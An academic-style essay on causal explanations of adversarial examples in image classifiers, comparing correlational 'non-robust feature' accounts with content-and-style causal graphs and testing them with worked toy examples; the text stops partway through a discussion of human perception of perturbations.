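# Causal accounts of adversarial examples: content, style and what classifiers rely on

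## Background: adversarial examples, predictive features and causal graphs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model errs while a human's judgement of the input stays the same. In the standard case, someone changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and a network that had classified the photograph correctly now labels it "ostrich". Causal accounts of this failure start from a model of how the image came about. They divide the factors behind an image into content, which is causally tied to the label, and style, which is only correlated with it, and trace the errors to a classifier's reliance on style. These accounts grew out of an older explanation that uses correlation alone.

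### Attacks and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label they chose, and found a tiny one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the changes averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. Handwritten digits under noise of standard deviation 1 were hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right, while deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced a simple linear classifier's accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, even ones trained on an entirely separate set of images, so quirks of a single training run cannot fully explain the errors.

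Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and asks how much damage it can do. The attacker looks for a norm-bounded perturbation δ that solves

$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the images within the budget ε form what the literature calls an ε-ball around x. A common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Some experiments use the ℓ2 norm instead, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

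Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network, so attackers follow the gradient of the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a one-step method that moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. They attributed the vulnerability to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets thousands of tiny changes push the output in the same direction and add up. A stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and returns to the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it.

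The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

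The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network to resist it. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

That figure has since risen a good deal. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of clean test images correctly but only 75.28% of those attacked at a budget of 8/255, so attacks still lower its accuracy by about 18 percentage points. It is also less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% of them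 right. It is not obvious why resistance to invisible changes should reduce accuracy on unchanged images, but the correlational account offers an explanation.

### Features that predict the label and break under attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they learn real but brittle patterns in the data. Their definitions assume two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

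- A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label strongly enough that $\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,y] \ge \rho$, where 𝔼 is the average over images x and their labels y.
- It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ(x), such as the ε-ball: $\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} f(x+\delta)\,y\big] \ge \gamma$.
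- It is a *useful, non-robust feature* if it is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both useful and non-robust. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel value is 0.01·y plus independent noise of standard deviation 1, where y is the label. A single pixel barely predicts the label, but the average of all the pixels equals 0.01·y plus noise of standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 84% of the time and its correlation with the label is about 0.71. If an attacker moves every pixel against the label by 0.02, a fiftieth of the noise's standard deviation, the average becomes −0.01·y plus the same noise. The correlation flips to −0.71 and accuracy drops to 16%.

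Ordinary training does not discourage reliance on such a feature, because the loss on clean data depends only on how well a feature predicts. Adversarial training does penalise it. On this account, adversarially trained models are less accurate on clean images because they lose what the feature contributed.

Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment to test whether real photographs contain features of this kind. They first trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they then chose a target class t and ran 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to find a nearly identical image that the network assigned to t. They stored the new image with t as its label. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, with frogs marked as trucks, for example. Finally, they trained a fresh network on this set alone and tested it on the original test images with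 the original labels. They repeated the procedure on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad animal classes.

| Training set | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. With random targets, what a person sees in the picture has no relation to the label, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations. The fixed rule is a harsher test because it relabels every class as the next one in the list. What a person sees then predicts the training label perfectly but predicts the wrong answer at test time. A network that had learned only from visible shapes would get almost everything wrong, so 43.7% is stronger evidence of learning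 from the perturbations than the higher score with random targets. The fixed rule also avoids a small weakness of the random version, in which the perturbations carry a little robust information about the target class, as Gabriel Goh found and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

They also ran the experiment in the other direction. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It scored 85.4% on clean images and 48.2% under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a normal network under the same attack. Changing only the data had produced a fair amount of robustness.

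The relabelling result also holds outside everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated it on five medical datasets in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the relabelling result does not show that every adversarial example works through useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that do not.

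Mouton and colleagues also tested networks under changed conditions without an attack. On clean tissue slides, a normal network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one scored 76.08%. On slides with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar corruptions, the normal network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one scored 45.78%. They attribute the normal network's drop to its reliance on non-robust features. If they are right, the correlations behind those features depend on conditions that stay the same in a test set from the same source as the training data.

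### Seeing and doing

Under the 2019 definitions, non-robust features have a real correlation with the label, and it carries over to new images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a prevailing view of these features as "spurious shortcuts", but nothing in the definitions makes them spurious. "Spurious" is a causal word, meaning that two things go together without either causing the other. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe reasonably well. Changing the stork population would not change the birth rate, and a model that captures only the correlation cannot represent the difference between predicting the birth rate and changing it.

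A medical example with three variables is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The variables are a patient's age A, the treatment T and the health outcome H. Age affects which patients get the drug, and age and the drug both affect recovery. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, use this case, and the numbers below are invented to fit it. A structural causal model, which Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, define in general form, computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term U:

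$$A \leftarrow f_A(U_A), \qquad T \leftarrow f_T(A, U_T), \qquad H \leftarrow f_H(A, T, U_H)$$

The arrows in the rules stand for assignment, so one cannot rearrange the third rule to compute age from recovery, as one could with an equation. The model's graph has arrows A → T, A → H and T → H, and the joint distribution factorizes to match: P(A, T, H) = P(A) P(T | A) P(H | A, T).

Suppose half the patients are old, and doctors give a drug to 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% among young patients and from 20% to 40% among old ones. Yet overall, 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 68% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients are old. Age is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome that distorts the correlation between them.

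An intervention, written do(·), sets a variable or replaces the rule that produces it and leaves the other rules alone. A *hard* intervention on T discards f_T altogether: a coin decides who gets the drug, say, or everyone gets it. This removes the arrow from age to treatment, and with it the confounding. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug is

$$P(H{=}1 \mid do(T{=}1)) = \sum_a P(H{=}1 \mid a, T{=}1)\,P(a) = 0.5\cdot 0.9 + 0.5\cdot 0.4 = 0.65$$

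The observed rate P(H=1 | T=1) weights the same two recovery rates by the ages of the patients who actually got the drug, 0.2 and 0.8, and comes to 0.50. A *soft* intervention changes the rule for T but keeps age among its inputs. A subsidy that raises the treatment rate by ten points in both age groups would be one. Eberhardt and Scheines, who call the two kinds structural and parametric, stress that a soft intervention leaves confounding in place, and the example bears them out:

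| | Recovery among treated | Recovery among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 68% |
| Soft intervention (subsidy) | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Hard intervention (coin toss) | 65% | 50% |

Recovery has arrows coming in from both age and treatment, which makes it a *collider*, a common effect of two causes. Age and treatment are independent under the coin toss, but among patients who recovered, 67% of the old ones had the drug, against 53% of the young ones. An old patient was unlikely to recover without the drug, so one who did recover probably had it. This link appears because the outcome is already known, even though age still has no influence on who gets the drug.

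Both ideas apply to images. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) treats an attack as a soft intervention on the perturbation, and do(perturbation = 0) recovers the natural images. In its graph, the image is a collider of content and style, so style becomes informative about the label once a classifier conditions on the image.

### The circularity complaint

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) argue in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* that the correlational account is circular, because it attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features but can define those features only as whatever adversarial perturbations change.

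This criticism of the definitions seems right. They sort features by what an attack does to them, so a feature's category can change with the attack. In the invented example with 10,000 pixels, if an attacker can change each pixel by only 0.005, the average keeps a correlation of about 0.35 with the label. It now counts as robustly useful, although neither the image nor the label has changed. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow some odd cases, such as a useful robust feature combined with a useless brittle one.

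The relabelling experiment is harder to dismiss as circular. Networks trained on the wrong labels could have scored 10% on clean images, but they scored far more. The perturbations therefore carry information about the target class that also holds for unmodified images. This is a finding about the data that no definition guarantees. Tang and colleagues accept that the features are predictive, but they want a description of them that does not mention an attack.

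Their own proposal is that confounding causes the brittleness. Vertical edges are common in images of the digit 1, so a classifier can do well by counting them without learning the digit's shape. Adding a few faint edges is much easier for an attacker than redrawing the digit. This account explains the brittleness without defining anything in terms of it. But it requires a reason why the edges are not simply part of what makes the digit a 1, and that reason depends on the causal graph one draws for the image.

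## Causal models that split an image into content and style

A causal account of adversarial examples requires a graph of how an image and its label are generated, and researchers have proposed several. In all of them, an attacker changes something other than the content. The graphs differ on whether what the attacker changes is correlated with the label in ordinary data. This matters because a classifier benefits from relying on style only if style helps predict the label.

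### Graphs with independent style

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, use handwritten digits as their example. Their basic graph has three arrows, all pointing into the image X:

$$Y \to X, \qquad Z \to X, \qquad M \to X$$

The classifier Deep CAMA is a generative model in which an image X has three causes. Y is the digit. Z stands for causes that nobody can manipulate in the situation at hand, such as a person's handwriting, and M for causes that someone can manipulate, such as the digit's rotation or position. The three causes are independent, so the joint distribution is P(Y) P(Z) P(M) P(X | Y, Z, M).

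They define a valid attack as an intervention on M. The attacker picks a new value for M, and the same rule that produced the original image produces the attacked one from that value and the original Y and Z. Changing Y does not count because it changes the right answer, and Z is by definition something the attacker cannot change. Since the rule does not change, a classifier that had learned it could in principle work out what the attacker did and still recover the digit.

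This definition suits a rotated digit better than a norm-bounded perturbation. An attack such as PGD computes its perturbation from the label and the network's gradients, so the manipulation depends on Y. Zhang, Zhang and Li first describe such attacks as a special kind of intervention on M. They later say these attacks may not be valid, because a manipulation that depends on Y could change the true class. They also say their design excludes gradient-based attacks, but they still test Deep CAMA against them.

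The graph behind CausalAdv, by Yonggang Zhang and colleagues, makes room for this dependence:

$$C \to X \leftarrow S, \qquad C \to Y, \qquad (X, Y, \theta) \to E, \qquad (X, E) \to \tilde X$$

C contains all the content-related causes of the natural image X, and S contains the rest. By assumption, S is independent of C, and only C affects the label Y. E is the perturbation, and X̃ = X + E is the image the network receives. A rule E ← g(X, Y, θ, U_E) produces the perturbation from the image, the label, the network's parameters θ and leftover randomness U_E, such as the random starting point of PGD.

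Natural data corresponds to do(E = 0), and an attack is a soft intervention that replaces the rule g with a search for the allowed perturbation that raises the network's loss most. The *adversarial distribution* P_θ(X̃, Y) is the joint distribution of perturbed images and labels under this new rule. Each network has its own adversarial distribution, which shifts whenever training changes θ. Removing the arrow from θ to E gives a black-box attack, made without access to the target network, and removing the arrow from X to E gives a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

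An attack defined this way changes neither content nor style, since both are upstream of the perturbation. The definition therefore does not include the claim that attacks work through style, so Zhang and colleagues have to argue for it.

### Graphs in which style and label are correlated

Zhang, Zhang and Li also draw two variants of their graph. In one, Y causes M, and in the other, a confounder causes both. Take some invented numbers for the first variant. A dataset has equally many 1s and 7s, and people slant 80% of their 1s but only 20% of their 7s. Then 80% of slanted digits are 1s. If someone slants every digit on purpose, only half of the slanted digits are 1s:

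$$P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{slanted}) = 0.8, \qquad P(Y{=}1 \mid do(\text{slanted})) = 0.5$$

Deep CAMA leaves out the extra arrows on the grounds that an intervention on M cuts every arrow into it. This is right for the attacked images, but a classifier learns from images collected before any attack, and in those the slant still predicts the digit. The omitted arrow would explain why a network relies on slant at all. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper found the independence assumption simplistic but reasonable because manipulations do not affect the label, though they can still be correlated with it.

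NeurIPS's 2020 meta-review of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* went further and called the causal side of the work "somewhat decorative", because do(·) is the same as ordinary conditioning in such a simple model. This is correct for the basic graph, where nothing points into M and P(x, y | do(m)) therefore equals P(x, y | m), as Zhang, Zhang and Li note. In the variants the two quantities differ, as 0.5 and 0.8 do above, so the causal notation would serve some purpose there.

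The graph of Tang and colleagues has correlation at its centre. They write C for a confounder, which is written U here to keep it apart from content:

$$X \leftarrow U \to Y, \qquad X \to Y$$

The arrow X → Y is the relation they want a classifier to learn. Because of U, the observed P(Y | X) differs from the causal P(Y | do(X)), and they call the difference the confounding effect. An attack towards a wrong class ŷ then solves

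$$\max_{\delta}\; P(Y{=}\hat y \mid X{=}x{+}\delta) - P(Y{=}\hat y \mid do(X{=}x{+}\delta))$$

within the usual budget, subject to the condition that P(Y=ŷ | do(X=x+δ)) stays equal to P(Y=ŷ | do(X=x)). The condition expresses the requirement that the perturbation leave the meaningful structure of the image alone. It also settles the conclusion in advance. If the causal part cannot move, whatever the attacker gains has to come from the remainder, and the remainder is confounding by definition.

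The definition of Y is also a problem. Tang and colleagues describe Y as the prediction, but a network computes its prediction from the image alone. An arrow from U to Y that bypasses the image therefore makes sense only if Y is the true label.

In a small supporting experiment, they built a dataset in which geometric shapes determine the class and blocks of colour only correlate with it, trained an ordinary network, and attacked it with PGD. The perturbations mostly altered the colour blocks. So attacks do exploit a confounded pattern when one exists and is easy to change, although the experiment does not measure how common such patterns are in photographs. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) uses much the same graph for text and includes a passage's style among the confounders of its wording and label.

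Correlation can also arise without a separate confounder. In the model of von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, content may cause style, but style may not cause content:

$$c \leftarrow f_c(u_c), \qquad s \leftarrow f_s(c, u_s), \qquad x = f(c, s)$$

The noise terms u_c and u_s are independent, and the function f that renders the image is invertible. One of the test datasets contains rendered hares whose colour tends to match the background and the lighting, to imitate the camouflage of Arctic hares.

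The model describes data augmentation, the practice of training on cropped or recoloured copies of images, and includes no label or attacker. An augmented copy is a counterfactual that shows what the image would have been if content and noise had stayed the same but style had followed a different rule, do(s ← f̃_s(c, u_s, u_A)), where u_A is the randomness of the augmentation. The model extends easily to attacks, though von Kügelgen and colleagues do not take this step. If an adversary picks the worst value of u_A instead of leaving it to chance, the attack is a soft intervention on style with content held fixed. If one also adds an arrow from content to a label, style and label share a cause and will usually be correlated. The variable s still counts as style, because the only requirement is that changing it would not change the label.

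Other work also disagrees about whether content and style are independent. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes LaCIM, a method that lets style and content be confounded and learns a separate joint distribution for each source of data. The best version of another method, CSG, assumes that they are independent. In the survey's example of a bad shortcut, content and style are correlated. Grass predicts the label "cow" in photographs from alpine pastures but not in photographs taken on a beach.

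### Choosing what to attack from the graph

An attacker can use a causal graph as well. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces CADE, a method that uses the graph to choose which variables to change and then works out what else would change as a result. For example, someone who edits the income on a loan application must also edit the debt-to-income ratio, or the figures will be inconsistent.

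They explain the choice of variables with a linear model in which y is the quantity to predict:

$$x_1 \leftarrow u_1, \qquad y \leftarrow a x_1 + u_y, \qquad x_3 \leftarrow u_3, \qquad x_2 \leftarrow b x_3 + c y + u_2$$

So x₁ is a cause of y, x₂ is an effect of y, and x₃ is a co-parent, meaning another cause of that same effect. If a, b, c and all the noise variances equal 1, the best linear prediction works out as

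$$\hat y = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$$

Raising x₂ by 1 changes the prediction by a half, although y has not changed. Raising x₃ by 1 also raises x₂ by 1, and the two contributions cancel. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that changing the rule that generates an effect of y changes P(y | x), while changing the rule that generates a co-parent that is not an effect of y leaves P(y | x) unchanged. An attacker should therefore target the label's effects.

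For images, CADE changes hidden factors and renders a new picture. In one experiment, networks estimated the angle of a pendulum from a picture that also showed its shadow. The pendulum's angle affects the shadow's length and position, and the angle of the light is a co-parent, meaning that it also affects the shadow. When CADE had access to the gradients of a ResNet-50 network, changing the shadow's length fooled the network 98.6% of the time, changing its position 95.0%, and changing the light angle 75.3%.

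The theory predicts this order, but an attack that should have had almost no effect succeeded three times out of four. Cai and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses that the gradients exposed and flaws in the generated pictures. Gradients cannot fully explain the result, since random changes to the light angle still fooled the network 57.7% of the time. In a synthetic dataset where the network received every variable directly, changing the co-parent had no effect.

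CADE's changes are often visible and exceed any small limit on pixel changes, so defences against norm-bounded perturbations do little to stop them. On photographs of faces, PGD examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained one 0.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for CADE's examples.

### The argument from independent style

In the CausalAdv paper, Zhang and colleagues make the most explicit argument that adversarial examples exploit style. They also use it to explain why some features are useful but not robust, which Ilyas and colleagues had observed without giving a cause.

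1. Content and style are independent causes of the image, and only content affects the label.
2. The image is a collider. Given X, the path S → X ← C → Y is open, so style and label are correlated.
3. A network can therefore do well on its training data by fitting this correlation, even if it drops the real content.
4. It will also do well on natural test images, as long as the correlation is the same there. Zhang and colleagues regard the relabelling experiment, in which networks learned from images with wrong labels, as consistent with this.
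5. The natural and adversarial distributions can each be expanded over the possible styles s:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_s P(s \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, s), \qquad P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X) = \sum_s P_\theta(s \mid \tilde X)\, P_\theta(Y \mid \tilde X, s)$$

6. An imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style of an image, such as its textures. The first factor therefore stays about the same, and the attack must work by changing the second factor, the association between label and style given the image.
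7. So adversarial vulnerability originates in the network's excessive reliance on spurious correlations between style and label.

The second step is correct, but the third does not follow from it, because the correlation in step 2 exists only given the image, and the image is the classifier's only input. None of these papers discusses this problem.

D-separation, a rule for reading independence off a graph, is the standard way to check such claims. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. A collider blocks a path unless its value, or the value of a variable downstream of it, is known. Any other variable on a path blocks the path only if its value is known. In CausalAdv's graph, every path from S to Y runs through a collider (X, E or X̃), so S and Y are independent until one of these is known.

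This has a direct consequence for features. Let f be a feature that depends on style alone, scaled to mean 0 as in the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. Independence gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(S)\,] = \mathbb{E}[y]\cdot\mathbb{E}[f(S)] = 0$$

If style is independent of the label, a feature that depends only on style is not ρ-useful for any ρ > 0. But style can explain the relabelling experiment only if such features are useful. A network that had learned only label-independent style would have done no better than guessing on clean images, far below the scores that Ilyas and colleagues reported.

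### A test with two coins

A small example shows the problem. Let C and S be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let X = C + S and Y = C. If X is 0 or 2, the label Y is certain. If X is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing S as well would then determine Y, because S = 0 implies Y = 1 and S = 1 implies Y = 0. This is the correlation of step 2, which is perfect when X = 1. A classifier given only X has to guess in that case, so its accuracy is at most 75%. S alone predicts Y no better than chance.

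The argument gains nothing from the fact that real images, unlike a sum, may show their style plainly. If style can be read off the image, knowing the style adds nothing to knowing the image, so P(Y | X, s) equals P(Y | X) and the correlation given the image disappears. The classifier then has no extra correlation to use, and if the image hides the style, the classifier cannot use it either.

The coins also show that the expansion in step 5 cannot identify what an attack exploits. Take a classifier that predicts 0 when X = 0 and predicts 1 otherwise, which is as accurate as any. Let an attacker move X by at most 1, within the range 0 to 2. (This is a huge budget for so small an image, but the algebra is the same for a small one.)

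| C (= Y) | S | Natural X | Prediction | Attacked X̃ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 25%. When the result is expanded over styles, it matches step 6. For each value of the image, the two styles are as probable after the attack as before, and only P(Y | X, s) has changed. But style and label are uncorrelated, so the classifier was not exploiting a correlation between them.

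The same sum can run over content, as Σ_c P(c | X) P(Y | X, c). The second factor then stays fixed, because the label is the content, and only P(c | X) changes. By the reasoning of step 6, the attack would have worked entirely through content. But the expansion is an identity that holds for any variable, so it cannot show which variable the attack worked through.

Style can cause errors even when it is independent of the label. If someone set S to 1 for every image, the same classifier's accuracy would drop from 75% to 50%. It would be wrong whenever C = 0, because it was trained on a mixture of styles. A similar effect may partly explain why changing the light angle fooled the pendulum networks, which received only a picture and not the angle itself.

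A network could also learn to depend on style by chance from a finite training set, and an attacker could then exploit that dependence. The resulting errors would resemble adversarial bugs, which do not directly use predictive features. CausalAdv's graph allows for both kinds of failure, but it cannot explain features that predict the labels of new images.

### When style and label share a cause

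Adding a confounder changes the result. Let U be a fair coin, let C copy U, and let Y = C as before. Let S copy U nine times out of ten. The path S ← U → C → Y contains no collider, so it is open without any conditioning, and S agrees with Y 90% of the time. If S and Y take the values +1 and −1, their correlation is 0.8.

Suppose the image shows the content blurrily, so that a classifier reads it correctly 80% of the time. The style appears as a faint mark that the classifier can read without error, and the mark matches the correct label 90% of the time. When the content reading and the mark disagree, the odds that the mark is right are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.18 to 0.08. The most accurate classifier therefore always follows the mark and is right 90% of the time. An attacker who can flip the mark reduces this classifier's accuracy to 0%. A classifier that used only the content would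 be right 80% of the time with or without the attack.

This toy world reproduces the main findings behind the correlational account. Resisting the attack lowers clean accuracy by ten points. In the relabelling experiment, each image gets a random target as its new label, and its mark is set to match. A new network trained on these images learns to classify by the mark and scores 90% on clean images. If S were a coin flip independent of the true label, the network would score 50%.

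The same check sorts the other graphs:

| Graph | Open path between style and label | Can style alone predict the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA, basic graph | none | no |
| Deep CAMA, label causes M | Y → M | yes |
| Deep CAMA, confounded | M ← confounder → Y | yes |
| CausalAdv | none | no |
| Tang and colleagues | U → Y | yes |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, with a label added | S ← C → Y | yes, if content does affect style |

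Style can predict the label only under some assumption like the one Tang and colleagues make, that confounding causes the vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues call that assumption strong and present their own weaker assumptions as an advantage. CausalAdv could adopt such an assumption by letting S depend on C. Its explanation would then work through ordinary correlation and would not need the collider, but its training method would have to change, because it uses the independence of content and style to separate them.

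An open path explains why style is useful for predicting the label, but not why it is non-robust, that is, why a small perturbation can destroy the prediction. In the example with the faint mark, the prediction was brittle because the mark was faint. If the content had been faint and the style bold, the attacker would have flipped the content instead, even though the arrows in the causal graph would have been the same.

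## What counts as content when the label is a human judgement

Whether style can predict the label depends on the causal graph, which depends partly on where the labels came from. Schölkopf and colleagues describe three ways of producing labelled handwritten digits. All three could yield the same images with the same labels, so no amount of data would distinguish them, but "content" means something different in each.

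### Three ways to label a digit

In the first case, a writer receives a list of digits and draws them. The label Y is the digit on the list, and it causes the image X. A classifier therefore predicts a cause from its effect, which is called anticausal learning. Content is the digit on the list, and style is everything else that shapes the drawing, such as its slant.

In the second case, the writer decides what to draw and records each choice beside the drawing. The intention I causes both the image X and the label Y (X ← I → Y), so the classifier predicts one effect of the intention from the other. The content is now the intention. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) describes MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, in similar terms. It treats the brain state of a person who means to write a 7 as the cause of the image, and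 the label "7" as a coarse property that many such brain states share. Someone who puts a dash through a 7 and someone who doesn't are in different brain states, but both states have the label "7".

In the third case, annotators look at finished images and label what they see (X → Y). The writer's intention still affects the label, but only through the image. Content is whatever in the image affects the annotators' label, even if it is unrelated to the digit the writer intended.

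Suppose a writer means to draw a 7 but makes the top bar so short that everyone reads a 1. The label is 7 if it comes from a list or from the writer's own record, and 1 if it comes from annotators. A habit of drawing short bars is therefore content when annotators supply the label, because it affects the label, and style in the other two cases, because it affects only the image.

### The argument that nothing is confounded

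When annotators supply the labels, the rule for the label is Y ← f(X, U), where U stands for the annotators' own variability, such as lapses of attention. If U is independent of everything that went into making the image, then

$$P(Y{=}y \mid do(X{=}x)) = P(f(x,U)=y) = P(Y{=}y \mid X{=}x)$$

The first equality holds by the definition of an intervention on X, and the second follows from the independence of U. The difference between the two outer terms, which Tang and colleagues call the confounding effect, is therefore zero, so a defence that tries to estimate P(Y | do(X)) instead of P(Y | X) has no confounding to correct.

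*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with the best-known version of this argument, in a dialogue between two fictional students. The paper introduces a training method that looks for patterns whose relation to the label stays the same across several datasets. One student, Irma, recalls a lecture in which Schölkopf called digit recognition anticausal. The other, Eric, disagrees and thinks most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal, because the machine imitates the process by which people turn pixels into labels. Dataset builders often use several annotators per image to make that process nearly deterministic. If the labelling process is also the same everywhere, P(Y | X) will be stable, and Irma concludes that ordinary training should usually work.

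She also points out exceptions, such as when the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, so nobody produced the label by looking at the image. Confounding can also return when people do label the images. If annotators can see a folder name, it might tell them something about the picture's origin that isn't in its pixels.

Another limit of the equation, which matters more for attacks, is that P(Y | X=x) is defined only for images that can occur in the data. A perturbed photograph may never occur naturally, so a network could match the annotators on every natural image and still fail under attack, even without confounding.

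### Whole images and parts of images

Arjovsky and colleagues open the same paper with a classifier that uses pasture as a shortcut for "cow", and they attribute such errors to confounding in how people collect data. This seems to contradict Eric, since people presumably labelled the cows by looking at them.

The two claims are compatible if we distinguish the whole image from its parts. Nothing confounds the relationship between the whole image and the annotators' label. But pasture and cows appear together because of where people take photographs, and the cow makes an annotator say "cow", so pasture predicts the label without affecting it. None of these papers draws this distinction, but the earlier example of the faint mark illustrates it.

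In that example, the blurry shape showed the true class 80% of the time and the mark matched the true class 90% of the time. If annotators relabel the same images by reading the shape and ignoring the mark, the new label is by definition what the shape looks like. If the two kinds of error are independent, the mark matches this new label 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time.

| Source of the label | What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when an attacker sets the mark |
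|---|---|---|---|
| True class | mark | 90% | 0% |
| True class | shape | 80% | 80% |
| Annotators | mark | 74% | 0% |
| Annotators | shape | 100% | 100% |

With annotators' labels, a classifier no longer has a good reason to follow the mark, because the shape alone determines the label. But the mark still has a correlation of 0.48 with the label, which makes it a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. A network trained only on relabelled marks would score 74% on clean images, compared with 50% for guessing. The relabelling experiment therefore cannot show which kind of label a dataset has.

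The two cases differ in how robustness affects accuracy. With annotators' labels, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, so if robust networks are less accurate on clean images, it must be because they have not learned to recognize the shape well enough.

Why would a network follow the mark at all, then? Irma's answer is that spurious patterns are often easier to learn. In her example, a cause X₁ determines Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y:

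$$Y \leftarrow 10^6\, X_1\alpha_1, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow 10^6\, Y\alpha_2^{\top} e$$

The vectors α₁ and α₂ have length 1, and e is a number that differs between datasets. With twice as many input variables as training examples, many rules fit the data perfectly. A rule based on X₁ needs weights around a million, while one based on X₂ needs tiny weights. Common training methods favour small weights, so they produce a rule based on X₂, although its relation to Y changes with e.

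Schölkopf and colleagues accept that annotated images can be a causal problem, and they expect adversarial examples to be harder to find if a classifier approximates the causal mechanism. They add in a footnote that attacks can still exploit a poor approximation. On this view, adversarial examples for annotated photographs are errors in learning f, and removing confounders would not fix them. (Whether anticausal problems are more vulnerable is a separate hypothesis.)

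### Do people ignore what attacks change?

The example assumed that annotators pay no attention to the mark. If real perturbations affect people too, then they are partly content.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise, and the viewer had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations came from an attack on ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the eye's blurring. These perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the common limit. Viewers could notice a change this large, but people with unlimited time generally still named the original class.

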